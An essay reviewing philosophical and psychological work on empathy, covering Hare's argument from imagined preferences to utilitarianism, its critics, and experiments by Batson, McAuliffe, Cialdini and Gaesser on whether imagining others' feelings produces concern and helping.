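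*Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) reports that people familiar with an experience were less accurate at judging the feelings of someone who had been through it, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In the first study, 207 Americans watched young women describe real experiences, such as fearing a breakup or fighting with a parent, and rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions. Their ratings were compared with the women's own, made about a year later. Viewers who said they had been through a similar experience, or knew of one through someone close to them, were less accurate. Accuracy did not differ between viewers who imagined how they would feel themselves and those who imagined how the woman felt. The link between similar experience and lower accuracy held in three further studies, with 803 participants in all. In the last of them, viewers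 with a similar experience felt more personal distress, which partly explained their errors.

These findings are compatible with Nordgren's. Someone who has just been left out may appreciate how much exclusion hurts but still misjudge whether a particular person is angry, ashamed or afraid. The viewers' experiences also came from their own lives, so those who had been through a given experience may have differed from the other viewers in other ways.

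The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot imagine what some experiences are like until they have had them. She uses the example of having a first child. On her view, a childless person cannot imagine what this is like, and so cannot base a decision on how good or bad the imagined experience seems. Her argument is mainly about choosing one's own future, but it extends to other people. If a childless woman can't imagine what motherhood would be like for her, she presumably can't imagine what it is like for a friend who is a mother.

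Amy Kind argues that someone who hasn't had an experience may still be able to imagine it. In *What Imagination Teaches* (2020), she treats imagining as a skill that people can use to build an unfamiliar experience from related ones. The childless woman may have gone short of sleep for weeks, looked after a baby nephew, and loved somebody who depended on her entirely. She can combine these memories, strengthen some elements and remove others. Kind thinks practised imaginers can get further than Paul allows, though she doesn't claim that everyone can do this well.

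Kind seems right that having the relevant experience is a matter of degree. Even two mothers have not had the same experience, so if imagining an experience required having had exactly that one, Paul's argument would rule out imagining far more than first-time parenthood. But it is hard to know whether one has imagined the right experience. Eyal and colleagues mention sighted people who walk around blindfolded to find out what lifelong blindness is like. The blindfold probably teaches them more about suddenly losing one's sight, which a person blind from birth has never experienced. Without a blind person to ask, they might never discover the mistake.

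Having had the experience does not guarantee accuracy either. Israelashvili and colleagues cite a small study in which people who had given birth were no better at working out new mothers' thoughts and feelings than people who had not. This is compatible with Paul's point, which concerns what an experience is like. Someone can know what motherhood is like without knowing how a particular mother feels about it, but moral action usually affects a particular person, so that person's feelings matter too.

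### The demand for confirmation

If imagination cannot correct itself, it may need to be checked in conversation, as Verducci (1998) argues in *Moral Empathy*. She uses "moral empathy" for empathy that is likely to lead to moral action, and holds that it requires "dialogic confirmation", in which the other person says or shows that they have been understood. In her example, Sharon touches a plate straight from the oven, snatches her hand away and bends over it. An onlooker may infer from their own burns that she is in pain, but this generalises from a single case, their own. Sharon's behaviour isn't conclusive either, since people can hide or fake their feelings. The onlooker therefore has to tell Sharon what they think she feels, or catch her eye and mirror the feeling, and see how she responds.

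One objection is that Sharon's confirmation also comes from her mind. If the onlooker can't be sure of her pain, they can't be sure what she means by her nod, and the confirmation would need confirming in turn. Verducci replies that nobody can have absolute knowledge of another mind, and that confirmation only adds more and better information. This answers the objection but weakens the requirement to confirm. If confirmation only adds evidence, it should be unnecessary when the evidence is already overwhelming. Someone who sees Sharon burn herself and immediately turns on the cold tap hardly lacks moral empathy for not having checked.

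The requirement is also too strict where the other person cannot answer. A baby can't confirm in words what its parents think it feels. The man on the train would have had to wake the sleeping woman to ask how she would feel about losing her wallet, and he could be fairly sure of the answer anyway. Even people who can answer may not be honest. An employee who is afraid of losing her job may assure her manager that she doesn't mind the overtime.

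It is more plausible to require that people check when they can and when they might well be wrong. Verducci's advice to teachers fits this requirement. She says that when one child has hurt another, an adult should guide both children into a conversation where they can discover the hurt, rather than simply telling the first child about it. But that conversation comes after the harm, and the point of imagining an act's effect is to prevent harm. The man with the piano can imagine his sister's reaction and then ring her to check before he sells anything.

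### Understanding why a feeling makes sense

The tests in these experiments measure whether someone picked the right word or number, not whether the feeling made sense to them. Suppose the man learns that his sister cried when the piano left the house. He might have predicted this exactly, because she cries whenever anything leaves the house, and still find it ridiculous. A friend might have expected her to be only a little sad, but understand at once that she cried because the piano was the last thing in the house their mother had touched every day. The man would score better on an accuracy test, but the sister would probably rather talk to the friend.

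The philosopher Olivia Bailey thinks this sort of understanding is valuable in its own right. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022), she describes empathy as taking up another person's perspective with feeling, so that one directly appreciates how their emotion makes sense. She calls the result humane understanding, and argues that people want it from one another even when it brings no further benefit. Karsten Stueber had earlier argued, in a related way, that people need to re-enact another person's thoughts in their own minds to understand them as that person's reasons for acting.

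Bailey's account explains why someone might go on imagining a friend's grief after the friend has described it in full. Accuracy still matters on this account. If the sister was crying because she had just quarrelled with her daughter, the friend has made sense of a grief the sister did not feel. But the friend could misjudge how sad the sister was by two points on a seven-point scale and still understand why she was sad. To find out whether imagining helps people understand the reason for someone's sadness, researchers would have to ask the sister whether the friend's explanation was right and whether she felt understood.

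## Whether fully imagining a preference means sharing it

A friend who understands why the sister cried over the piano may still not mind that it is gone. The British philosopher R. M. Hare would have said that such a friend had not fully understood her. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that anyone who fully imagines another person's suffering must be just as averse to suffering it themselves in that person's place. He combined this with two claims about moral language and concluded that people who think morally and get the facts right will agree with preference utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, with stronger preferences counting for more.

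### Hare's three premises

Hare's first premise is that moral judgements are prescriptive: they guide action and do not merely describe it. As Herold (2014) explains in *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation*, Hare thought that someone who says "I ought to do this" expresses a preference for doing it that they hold after weighing all their preferences against one another.

He also held that moral judgements are universalizable. Anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case with the same universal properties, which are properties one can describe without naming anybody. If the man on the train thinks he ought to take the sleeping woman's wallet, he must also think that somebody ought to take his wallet if he is ever in exactly her situation, with her worries and her wish to get home.

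People who accept both premises can still disagree about what is right. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, mentions a socialist who favours taxing the rich, whoever they happen to be. An opponent can apply the opposite view just as consistently, because the two differ over how much equality and property matter. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, notes that Hare's earlier *Freedom and Reason* (1963) left room for such disagreements, and that *Moral Thinking* was supposed to rule them out.

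Hare removed it with a third premise, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard later named conditional reflection. Suppose an onlooker watches someone's neck being broken and says he knows just how it feels, but wouldn't mind at all if it happened to him. Hare thought this onlooker must be either ignorant or insincere, and would show it if somebody offered to break his neck too. In general, Hare held that nobody can know that they would want something with a certain strength in another person's situation unless they now want it just as strongly for the case where they are in that situation.

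Hare meant an actual preference about a hypothetical case. In one of Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples, somebody who dislikes opera imagines being a person who longs to hear *Rigoletto*. If Hare is right, the opera hater now wants *Rigoletto* to be played if he were that person, but he doesn't have to want to hear it as he is.

The experiments on perspective taking are not evidence against this premise. Hare agreed that imagination is a very common source of error. He thought that people have to learn what others feel in ways other than imagining it, such as from what others tell them or from similarities in their circumstances and physiology. His claim was about people who already know what others feel and use their imagination to represent it.

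### The trumpet player and his neighbour

In an example Hare adapted from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, a man wants to play the trumpet and his neighbour hates the sound. Like the host who loves cherry pie, the player would go wrong if he relied on his own tastes, so Hare asked him to imagine being in the neighbour's situation with the neighbour's likes and dislikes.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that the player's wish to play has a strength of 3 and the neighbour's wish for quiet has a strength of 5. If the player fully imagines being the neighbour, then by conditional reflection he acquires a preference of strength 5 for quiet in the case where he is the neighbour. To judge that he ought to play, he would have to prefer playing in that case as well as in the actual one. But he cannot extend his wish to play to the imagined case, because it is weaker than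 his wish for quiet there. He can extend the wish for quiet to the actual case, since 5 is greater than 3, so he concludes that he ought not to play. A preference utilitarian would reach the same conclusion by subtracting 5 from 3.

Hare described this as turning a conflict between two people into a conflict within one. He compared it to a driver deciding whether to move his own bicycle to make room for his car. The driver weighs one of his preferences against another, and Hare thought the driver could treat somebody else's bicycle the same way once he had fully imagined being its owner.

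Now suppose that the player imagines his neighbour's evening as well as he can but acquires a preference for quiet of only 2. His wish to play is now the stronger one, and he can conclude that he ought to play. He still accepts that moral judgements express preferences, and he is willing for someone to play if he is ever in the neighbour's position. Hare can say that the player has made a mistake only if fully imagining the neighbour's preference would have given him one of equal strength. The argument therefore depends on conditional reflection, and it needs an exact match. (It also needs a common scale on which to compare two people's preferences. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, calls this assumption highly contentious and says that Hare more or less took it for granted.)

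The argument has a further difficulty when an act affects more than two people. In Rabinowicz's example, a professor would rather cycle to his office than drive, but two students, John and Mary, are waiting there and want him to come as soon as possible. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and John's and Mary's opposing preferences have strengths of 3 and 2. Their combined strength of 5 outweighs his 4, so a preference utilitarian would tell him to drive. But if he extends his own preference to the case in which he is John, it outweighs John's by 4 to 3, and in the case in which he is Mary, it outweighs hers by 4 to 2. The students' preferences are never added together, because each belongs to a different imagined case.

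Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to repair the argument. They proposed that the professor look for the single preference about all three cases that differs as little as possible from the three he started with. If he measures the difference like the straight-line distance between two points, the best choice is the average of 4, −3 and −2, which is −1/3, so he should drive. But other measures don't always favour the average. If he started with 6, 0 and −3, the average would be 1, but simply adding up the differences would favour 0. Rabinowicz says he can't explain why the measure that leads to utilitarianism is the one that gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians do not share.

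Even if Hare was right that people acquire preferences by fully imagining those of others, it is still difficult to say what they should do with their new preferences.

### Fires, thirst and desires one abhors

Herold quotes two philosophers who denied that imagined preferences match real ones. Bernard Williams wrote in 1985 that if his house caught fire, he would want with the greatest possible intensity to get himself and his family out. He already wanted this, and took some precautions because of it. But his present preference was much weaker than the one that would drive almost everything else from his mind during a fire, and he did not think it would be rational for it to be as strong. The example is effective because Williams is imagining himself, so misunderstanding somebody else can't explain why his present preference is weaker.

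Richard Brandt gave the example of thirst in 1988. Someone who has gone four hours without a drink on a hot day wants water because their dehydrated cells send a signal to the brain. Someone else can imagine this thirst vividly, but their cells aren't dehydrated, so whatever they come to want has a different cause. They may want not to be unpleasantly thirsty, but there is no reason to expect them to want a drink for the imagined case as much as they would if they were really thirsty.

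In other cases, imagining a preference seems to produce the opposite one. Herold imagines being a man with a strong desire to rape someone. This does not give him even a weak preference that he should act on the desire if he were that man. He prefers that he should not act on it, and that he should not have the desire at all. Rabinowicz says something similar about sadism. He knows that he would wish to cause pain if he were a sadist, but this does not make him now prefer that he cause pain in that case. He suggests that people do not endorse hypothetical preferences that they now regard as corrupt.

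A person may also lack a preference that others think they should have. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who live with severe and lasting inequality often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting much more. Someone who imagined being in their place with exactly their preferences would not want much to change either. Herold thinks people who imagine such lives rightly feel resentment on behalf of those who live them.

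Hare did not count preferences that are irrational or rest on mistakes. But a man may want to rape without having any facts wrong, and it may be rational for someone who cannot improve their situation to lower their hopes. Hare also distinguished everyday moral thinking from a more exacting kind that he called critical. He thought people are right to give no weight to cruel pleasures in everyday life, because the world is better when people think this way. In critical thinking, a sadist's informed and rational preferences count as much as anyone else's. Herold replies that this explains why it is useful to find such preferences worthless, but gives no reason to think they have any worth. Hare could add that a victim's aversion will nearly always be stronger than an attacker's desire. This would usually give the right verdict, but the objection is to counting the attacker's desire at all.

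Herold prefers to use imagination as he thinks Smith did, to find out what it would be proper for someone in a given position to feel. The trumpet player would then ask whether his neighbour could properly resent the noise. He could imagine the neighbour's position well and still feel differently, because the neighbour might be unreasonable. But he would need a standard for what it is proper to resent, and he could not get one just by copying the neighbour's feelings.

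### Knowledge or definition

Hare accepted that people often fail to acquire matching preferences. He said Brandt's example showed only how hard it is to fully represent a state one is not in. Physical causes can make this easier or harder, but he held that the connection between fully representing a state and having the matching desire is "conceptual". On this view, anyone who lacks the matching preference has not fully represented the other person's state.

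This diagnosis is sometimes plausible. Suppose the trumpet player says he knows how much the noise bothers his neighbour, then asks why the man can't just read in the kitchen. He probably hasn't thought about what it is like to hear the same eight bars through a wall for an hour, and his preference for quiet might well rise from 2 to 4 if he did. But Hare's claim requires it to reach 5, both for him and for everyone else who fully imagines the neighbour's state.

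Suppose two trumpet players live on either side of the same man. Both can predict which passages will make him put down his book and how much he would pay for an evening of silence. Both have listened to recordings of themselves through a wall and winced where he winces. One now has an aversion of 5 to hearing the trumpet in the neighbour's position, while the other has an aversion of 2. Hare has to say that the second player has failed to represent something. If he means something other than the preference, such as an overlooked headache, he is making a factual claim about what happens to people who overlook nothing. That claim could be false, and Williams's example suggests that it is, since he doesn't seem to have overlooked anything about fires. If only the preference itself is missing, then a matching preference is part of what Hare means by "fully", so no example could count against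 him, but only because of how he uses the word.

Hare suggested that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, and he did not think he was merely choosing a definition. On this view, thinking of the person about to go to the dentist as yourself means already wanting that person not to suffer. So if the trumpet player really thinks "that would be me" about the man trying to read, he already wants the man to have quiet.

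Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks that this conflicts with Hare's own account of prescriptive words. According to Hare, people prescribe when they tell someone to make something the case, but a prescriptive word does not have this effect inside an "if" clause. Someone who says "If I ought to pay my taxes, I will pay them" has not told anyone to pay taxes. The player's thought that he would want quiet if he were the neighbour is also hypothetical, so it is hard to see how he prescribes anything by thinking it. Rønnow-Rasmussen adds that even if "I" has a prescriptive element, people could presumably use a purely descriptive "I". Hare himself argued that people can always use an evaluative word descriptively. With a descriptive "I", the player could represent everything about being the neighbour and remain unmoved.

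The onlooker who says that he wouldn't mind a broken neck does not settle the matter either. He would object if somebody offered to break his neck, but he would then be facing an injury of his own, and most people care about their own future pain. The trumpet player's case is different because he knows that he will never become his neighbour.

Zeno Vendler, another of Hare's critics, thought that imagining being someone else means imagining the same situation from another point of view, not imagining a different situation. This would help Hare with the professor and his students, because all the professor's preferences would then be about one situation and he could weigh them together. But Rabinowicz argues that it would undermine conditional reflection. He thinks people endorse the preferences they would have in other circumstances because they care about themselves, and each of them is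 a particular person. If the professor only imagines the situation from John's point of view, the person waiting is still John, so the professor's concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt John's preference.

Simulation theory does not show that fully imagining a preference means sharing it. A player who simulates his neighbour only pretends to want quiet, and when he stops pretending, he may or may not have a real preference about what should happen if he were the neighbour. Perhaps most people do have one, but that would be a fact about their psychology and would not follow from what it means to represent a desire.

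### Representing suffering without being moved

If conditional reflection is true by definition, it cannot help Hare derive utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words and the facts. Herold accepts Hare's definition for the sake of argument, then asks why good moral thinking should require full representation in that sense. Telling the player that he has not fully represented his neighbour's wish for quiet would partly mean telling him that he does not share it, and he could reasonably ask why he should. One could answer that morality requires people to give everyone's preferences equal weight, which may be true but is very close to the utilitarianism Hare was trying to derive.

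Rabinowicz suggests that conditional reflection might instead be a requirement of rationality, at least for people who are at ease with the preferences they would have. This is plausible in ordinary cases. Someone who knows she will want her coat tonight but does not now care whether she will have it seems to be making some kind of mistake. But she will be the one who is cold, and she has nothing against wanting a coat. It would take a further argument to show that the trumpet player is irrational if he does not care what would happen to him if he were his neighbour. Williams also denied that it is rational for the strengths of the preferences to match even in one's own case.

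Hare's question, whether someone would accept the noise if they hated it as their neighbour does, is still useful. If they say they know how much he suffers and wouldn't mind it at all in his place, it is reasonable to suspect that they haven't thought about it much. The question may make them think again. But if they have thought about it carefully and still don't mind, the suspicion was wrong.

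Williams's and Brandt's examples do not refute the weaker claim that fully imagining someone's suffering produces some aversion to it. Williams did want to escape the imagined fire, though less than he would have wanted to escape a real one. The weaker claim would be enough for those who think the practised thief on the train cannot have fully grasped the woman's dismay if he had no wish to prevent it. Hare needs a stronger claim, because a player with an aversion of 2 may still conclude that he ought to play.

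Suppose that an agent represents the neighbour's suffering correctly in every respect that anyone can check, and is completely unmoved. If Hare's claim is factual, such an agent is impossible, and a single real example would refute the claim. Whether some people with psychopathy are examples is a matter for evidence. If the claim is a definition, the agent has not "fully" represented the suffering, but it still has the facts about the neighbour right, so telling it more about him would not help. It lacks a preference, and people who think it ought to have one need a reason other than its supposed ignorance.

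Even a matching preference would not amount to empathic concern. By Hare's principle, if the thief fully imagined being the woman, he would strongly prefer not to lose the wallet if he were her. That preference is about his own loss in an imaginary case. It bears on what he does to her only if he makes a moral judgement, which would have to apply to both the real case and the imaginary one. A thief who never asks what he ought to do could have the preference at full strength and still take her wallet without inconsistency.

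## Whether imagining another's feelings produces concern

Imagining the sleeping woman's position might cause a thief to feel concern for her, even if the meaning of "imagine" doesn't guarantee it. Psychologists have studied this for about fifty years, mostly with one kind of experiment.

### Three ways to listen to an interview

In the standard experiment, participants read or hear about a person in trouble. Beforehand, the researchers tell some of them to stay objective and others to imagine how the person feels. Some experiments add a third group, who imagine how they themselves would feel in that person's situation. Afterwards, all participants rate how strongly they feel emotions such as compassion and alarm, and some experiments also give them a chance to help.

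*Perspective-Taking* (Batson, Early, and Salvarani, 1997) compared all three instructions. Undergraduates listened to a fictitious pilot radio interview with a young woman in serious need. Those who imagined the woman's feelings reported empathic concern, while those who imagined how they would feel in her situation reported both concern and personal distress.

*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) gives figures for concern in this experiment. Compared with the objective group, concern was 0.55 standard deviations higher among those who imagined the woman's feelings and 0.84 higher among those who imagined how they would feel in her place. With only 20 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.6 either way, so those who imagined their own feelings may not really have been more concerned than those who imagined hers. Imagining oneself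 in the woman's place also produced distress, but these figures give no reason to think it produced less concern for her.

### When it is easy to leave

The extra distress matters because people can relieve it by getting away from the person who is suffering, without helping them. Batson used this difference to work out why people helped.

In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave, while others had to keep watching if they didn't swap. According to Themantic Education's teaching page *Key Theory & Studies*, about six in ten participants who thought Elaine was unlike them offered to swap when leaving was difficult, but only 18% did when it was easy. Among those who thought she was similar to them and could easily leave, 91% offered. Batson argues that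 similarity made people feel concern for Elaine, and leaving would not have helped her.

But nobody in that experiment had to imagine anything, and Batson's use of similarity to produce concern is hard to reconcile with his later finding that readers felt least for Kayla when she was most like them. Other studies by his group had participants listen to a taped interview with a suffering student. Oster (1991), in *The Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help*, reports the same pattern in those studies, with only the participants who felt empathy for the student helping at a high rate when escape was easy.

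Someone who imagines the effect of an act before doing it can always escape any discomfort by thinking about something else. If picturing the last stop makes the man on the train queasy, he can do this and still take the wallet. Concern for the woman would make that less attractive, because he would know that she would wake up without her wallet whether or not he was thinking about it.

In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues tested whether imagining oneself in another's place leads to moral action. In the first experiment, participants assigned themselves and another person to two tasks, one clearly more desirable. Imagining themselves in the other's place did little to make their decisions fairer. In the second, participants started with an assignment that benefited them and gave the other person nothing, and could change it so that both got something. This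 time, the same kind of imagining led more people to share. Perhaps such imagining works better when the unfairness is already plain, but two experiments with different choices are not enough to establish that.

### What people feel without instructions

When people told to imagine someone's feelings report more concern than people told to stay objective, imagining may have raised concern above its ordinary level, or staying objective may have lowered it below that level. To find out which, researchers need a third group that hears about the person without any instruction.

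McAuliffe and colleagues collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers, some of which included such a group. They averaged the differences in empathic concern, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Number of results | Difference in concern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other against no instruction | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| No instruction against staying objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
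| Imagine-other against staying objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine-self against staying objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| Imagine-other against imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

The first two rows show that telling people to imagine the other person's feelings made little or no difference to their concern, while telling them to stay objective reduced it by almost half a standard deviation. Only three studies compared telling people to imagine themselves in the other person's situation with giving no instruction. They found differences of 0.06, 0.08 and −0.21, which are too few to average.

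The estimate in the third row is based on by far the most data, but it is probably too high. If imagining adds 0.08 and staying objective takes away 0.45, the gap between them should be about 0.53. Of the 107 results in that row, 90 were statistically significant, which is more than one would expect from studies of their size. This suggests that researchers or journals left some nonsignificant results unpublished. McAuliffe and colleagues tried eight ways of correcting for such bias, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.67. They still think the effect is real and of medium size, partly because the estimates for the second row stayed between 0.36 and 0.53 under every correction.

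None of the studies behind the first row was large enough to detect a small effect reliably, so imagining another's feelings may increase concern slightly. But the averages make a large increase unlikely. In a preregistered experiment that McAuliffe and others published in 2018, people without instructions rated their concern at an average of 5.67 on a seven-point scale, and those who tried to stay objective averaged 5.07.

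In these experiments, imagining how someone felt did not raise concern well above its ordinary level. This suggests that most people who learn of someone's suffering are already concerned, and that telling them to imagine it adds little. The experiments therefore do not support the usual advice to imagine how others feel.

Imagining may still play a part in concern. People may imagine a sufferer's feelings without being told to, which would make the instruction redundant. McAuliffe and colleagues cite a study by Davis and others in which participants who responded naturally had the same sorts of thoughts about a victim as participants who tried to take her perspective. They also cite evidence that keeping people's minds busy with another task weakens empathy, as one would expect if empathy took some effort. Alternatively, as de Waal and others think, seeing someone suffer may produce a matching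 feeling automatically. The instruction would then be redundant because concern does not need deliberate imagining.

The fall in concern in the objective group doesn't decide between these explanations, because its instruction told people both to remain detached and not to get caught up in imagining what the person had been through. They may have felt less because they imagined less, or because they were trying to feel less. Some may only have reported less, because they took the instruction to mean that the researchers wanted them to be unemotional. All the results in the table come from people's ratings of their own emotions, and those told to imagine someone's feelings could also guess what was expected of them.

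These studies also presented participants with someone's suffering. The man on the train has heard no interview with the woman, and he may not think of her at all unless he pictures her waking up. McAuliffe and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical situations because people are often bad at predicting how they would feel about events that haven't happened. Their results therefore don't show whether imagining can produce concern in someone who would otherwise have thought only about the wallet.

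People may also avoid situations in which they would feel concern. *Empathy is hard work*, by Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, reports 11 studies in which 1,204 participants chose repeatedly between a task that required empathy and one that did not. They tended to avoid empathy. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, because its participants could not choose whether to hear about the person in need. Someone who expects that listening will make them care has a reason not to listen, especially if caring would demand a lot of them.

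McAuliffe and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly agreeable Westerners who hear about one sympathetically described person in need. Some experiments have found that imagining another's feelings increases concern mainly among people who are low in agreeableness or ordinarily feel little concern. If so, advising people to imagine another's feelings may help most with those who would not do so unprompted, but most of the experiments did not measure personality.

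### For whose sake people help

Batson believes that concern produces altruism, by which he means a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. *Altruism*, in the magazine In-Mind, lists three rival explanations in which people help for their own benefit: to end an unpleasant feeling, to avoid punishment such as guilt or blame, or to gain a reward. Batson agrees that helping often brings these benefits but thinks they are side effects. The experiments with easy escape were meant to rule out the explanation that people help to end an unpleasant feeling.

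In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued that taking someone's perspective, or being close to them, makes people see more of themselves in that person. They called this "oneness". They argued that help is not selfless if the helper's sense of self includes the person being helped.

In their first study, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, with options that ranged from doing nothing or providing an apartment guide to offering a rent-free place to live. They also rated their concern for the person and their oneness with them. The researchers measured oneness by asking the students to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how readily they would use the word "we" to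 describe themselves and that person.

Concern and oneness both correlated with willingness to help, at 0.45 and 0.76 respectively. But concern no longer predicted help once the researchers accounted for oneness. Oneness separately explained 30% of the variation in help, and concern explained 0.36%. The same pattern appeared in two more studies, with needs ranging from finding a phone to giving a home to a dead person's two children. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that concern is mainly an emotional signal of oneness and does little to cause help itself.

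This conclusion depends on what the oneness questions measured. Students felt about as much concern for an evicted acquaintance as for an evicted friend (4.36 and 4.21 out of 7), yet offered the friend much more help, so something besides concern must explain the difference. It could be oneness, but it could also be trust or a sense of what friends owe each other. If a student says "we" of herself and her sister and would let her sister move in, both answers may only show that they are close. The students also only said what they would do, without having to take anyone in.

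Experiments that vary the instruction avoid part of this problem because all participants hear about the same stranger. In *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging*, Batson (1997) used this method in two experiments with a young woman in need, and concluded that self-other merging did not explain why participants helped her. In *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, Sagarin, Lewis and others in Cialdini's group replied that he had not measured the rival motives properly, and argued that empathy by itself leads at best to superficial help. The group later used the imagining instructions too. In *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping* (2002), Maner, Luce and colleagues found the usual link between concern and help, but reported "still no evidence for altruism" after controlling for other motives.

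The philosopher May argues on conceptual grounds that merging fails to explain the help, whatever the experiments show. Cialdini and colleagues make this objection easier by conceding that people do not confuse their own bodies or circumstances with someone else's. Someone who feels one with a friend may wince when she stubs her toe, but his own toe will not hurt. Similarly, a helper who feels one with an evicted friend still knows that it is the friend who has nowhere to sleep. If he wants the friend to have a bed, and not for anything he would gain, calling the wish selfish seems to stretch the word "self" to include the people he loves.

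Cialdini and colleagues also argue from evolution. Closeness and familiarity are signs of shared genes, and helping someone who shares one's genes can spread those genes. This may explain why people came to care more about their relatives. But it does not show that they help in order to spread their genes, and most people who sit up all night with a sick child are not thinking about genes.

The dispute matters less for whether imagining leads to help than for how to describe the helper. Cialdini and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who took someone's perspective afterwards saw more of themselves in that person. On their account, imagining might still make the man on the train leave the wallet, by making the woman seem more like part of himself. But he would have empathic concern in Batson's sense only if he also wanted her to be all right for her own sake.

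### Favouring the person one imagines

Concern for someone can also lead people to treat others unfairly. McAuliffe and colleagues cite experiments from 1995 in which Batson, Klein, Highberger and Shaw found that participants who imagined a needy person's feelings were more likely to favour her unfairly than participants who stayed objective. In one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a drug that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the drug more or had waited longer. About three-quarters of those who imagined Sheri's feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those who stayed objective.

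Sympathy can have a similar effect in court. McAuliffe and colleagues describe an experiment by Bornstein in which mock jurors felt more sympathy for badly injured plaintiffs than for slightly injured ones. The jurors were also more likely to hold the defendant liable when the plaintiff was badly injured, although the evidence against the defendant was the same.

One reply is that these people imagined too few of those involved. The participants could have imagined the other children on the list as well as Sheri, and the jurors could have imagined being the defendant. There is some evidence that imagination can also help with larger groups. People usually feel less concern as the number of victims grows, but a 2018 study by Ministero and others suggests that imagining the victims' feelings may reduce this decline.

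The reply is right that the unfairness came partly from imagining only Sheri. But the participants had heard her interview and knew almost nothing about the other children, so they could not have imagined the others as well as they imagined her. With an interview from every family, they might have felt equally concerned for every child and wanted to move each one up the list. They would still have needed another way to decide the order, such as asking who was in most pain or who had waited longest.

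Batson treats altruism and commitment to justice as separate motives. Someone with both could strongly want Sheri to get the drug soon and still leave her in her place on the list. The participants who moved her up may also have cared about fairness, but they had just spent several minutes trying to feel what one child was feeling.

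## Imagining one's own act of helping, harming or meeting someone

The people who listened to Sheri's interview imagined a child's suffering that they had not caused. The man on the train is imagining something he might do, as is anyone who follows the usual advice to think, before acting, about how the act will feel to the other person. They have to picture their own action as well as the other person's feelings.

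### Dewey's dramatic rehearsal

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people deliberate by imagining their own acts. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he called this a "dramatic rehearsal" of the different things one might do. On his account, people mostly act from habit and start to deliberate when something gets in the way, such as a new impulse that conflicts with the habit. They imagine an act and see where it leads. Because they haven't actually carried it out, they can still drop it and try another. They decide when they imagine a course of action they can take without further conflict.

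Dewey was arguing partly against utilitarians who thought of deliberation as adding up future pleasures and pains. He thought people are drawn to or repelled by the scene as they imagine it, and that these present reactions guide their choice.

If the man with the piano pictures only how his sister will feel when it has gone, he may learn that she will be sad, but not what to do about it. If he imagines what he might do, he can compare selling the piano and telling her at Christmas, ringing her first, or offering it to her. In the first case he has to explain the empty space by the wall, and he may dislike himself as he does so. By imagining his own acts, he also considers that he will have to answer for them.

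A rehearsal can still go wrong in the same way as any other imagined interaction, because he makes up his sister's side of it. It can also serve any purpose, including a thief's plan for which stop to get off at. Even someone who means to help may decide against it after rehearsing. Gaesser (2013), in *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, suggests that imagining may make people less likely to help if they concentrate on the possible downsides for themselves, such as being hurt.

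### Imagining oneself helping

Gaesser and Schacter (2014), in *Episodic simulation and episodic memory can increase intentions to help others*, reported that people became more willing to help someone in need after imagining themselves helping. Episodic simulation means imagining an event at a particular time and place. It differs from imagine-other, since one can picture carrying a neighbour's sofa downstairs without thinking much about how the neighbour feels.

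Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues (2019), in *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality*, used a brain scanner to investigate how this works. Eighteen people read 40 short stories about people in need, such as a passenger being harassed on the subway. After each story, they spent a minute on one of four tasks. They imagined helping the person, remembered helping someone in a similar situation, thought up comments that website visitors might post about how to help, or considered the story's writing style and source. The website task controlled for thinking about help in general and for picturing something, and the style task controlled for reading the story.

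Participants later rated how likely they would be to help, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 5.44 for stories where they had imagined helping and 5.50 where they had remembered helping, compared with 4.53 across the two control tasks.

Part of this difference may come from the controls. McAuliffe and colleagues found that telling people to stay objective lowers their concern. Asking them to analyse a story's style may do the same. The website task is a better comparison, but the average of 4.53 combines it with the style task. People who have just spent a minute picturing themselves stepping in may also feel awkward about saying they wouldn't.

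Imagining might also make people more willing to help without making them more empathic. Gaesser had predicted the increase in willingness partly from research unrelated to morality. Before the 1976 American presidential election, people who imagined Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning came to think that candidate more likely to win. In another study, people who imagined the benefits of a local cable company's services said they were more willing to subscribe, and their answers predicted who had subscribed two or three months later. If imagining helping works the same way, people become more willing to help because helping seems more likely, and they need not understand or care about the other person more than before.

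### Vivid scenes and other minds

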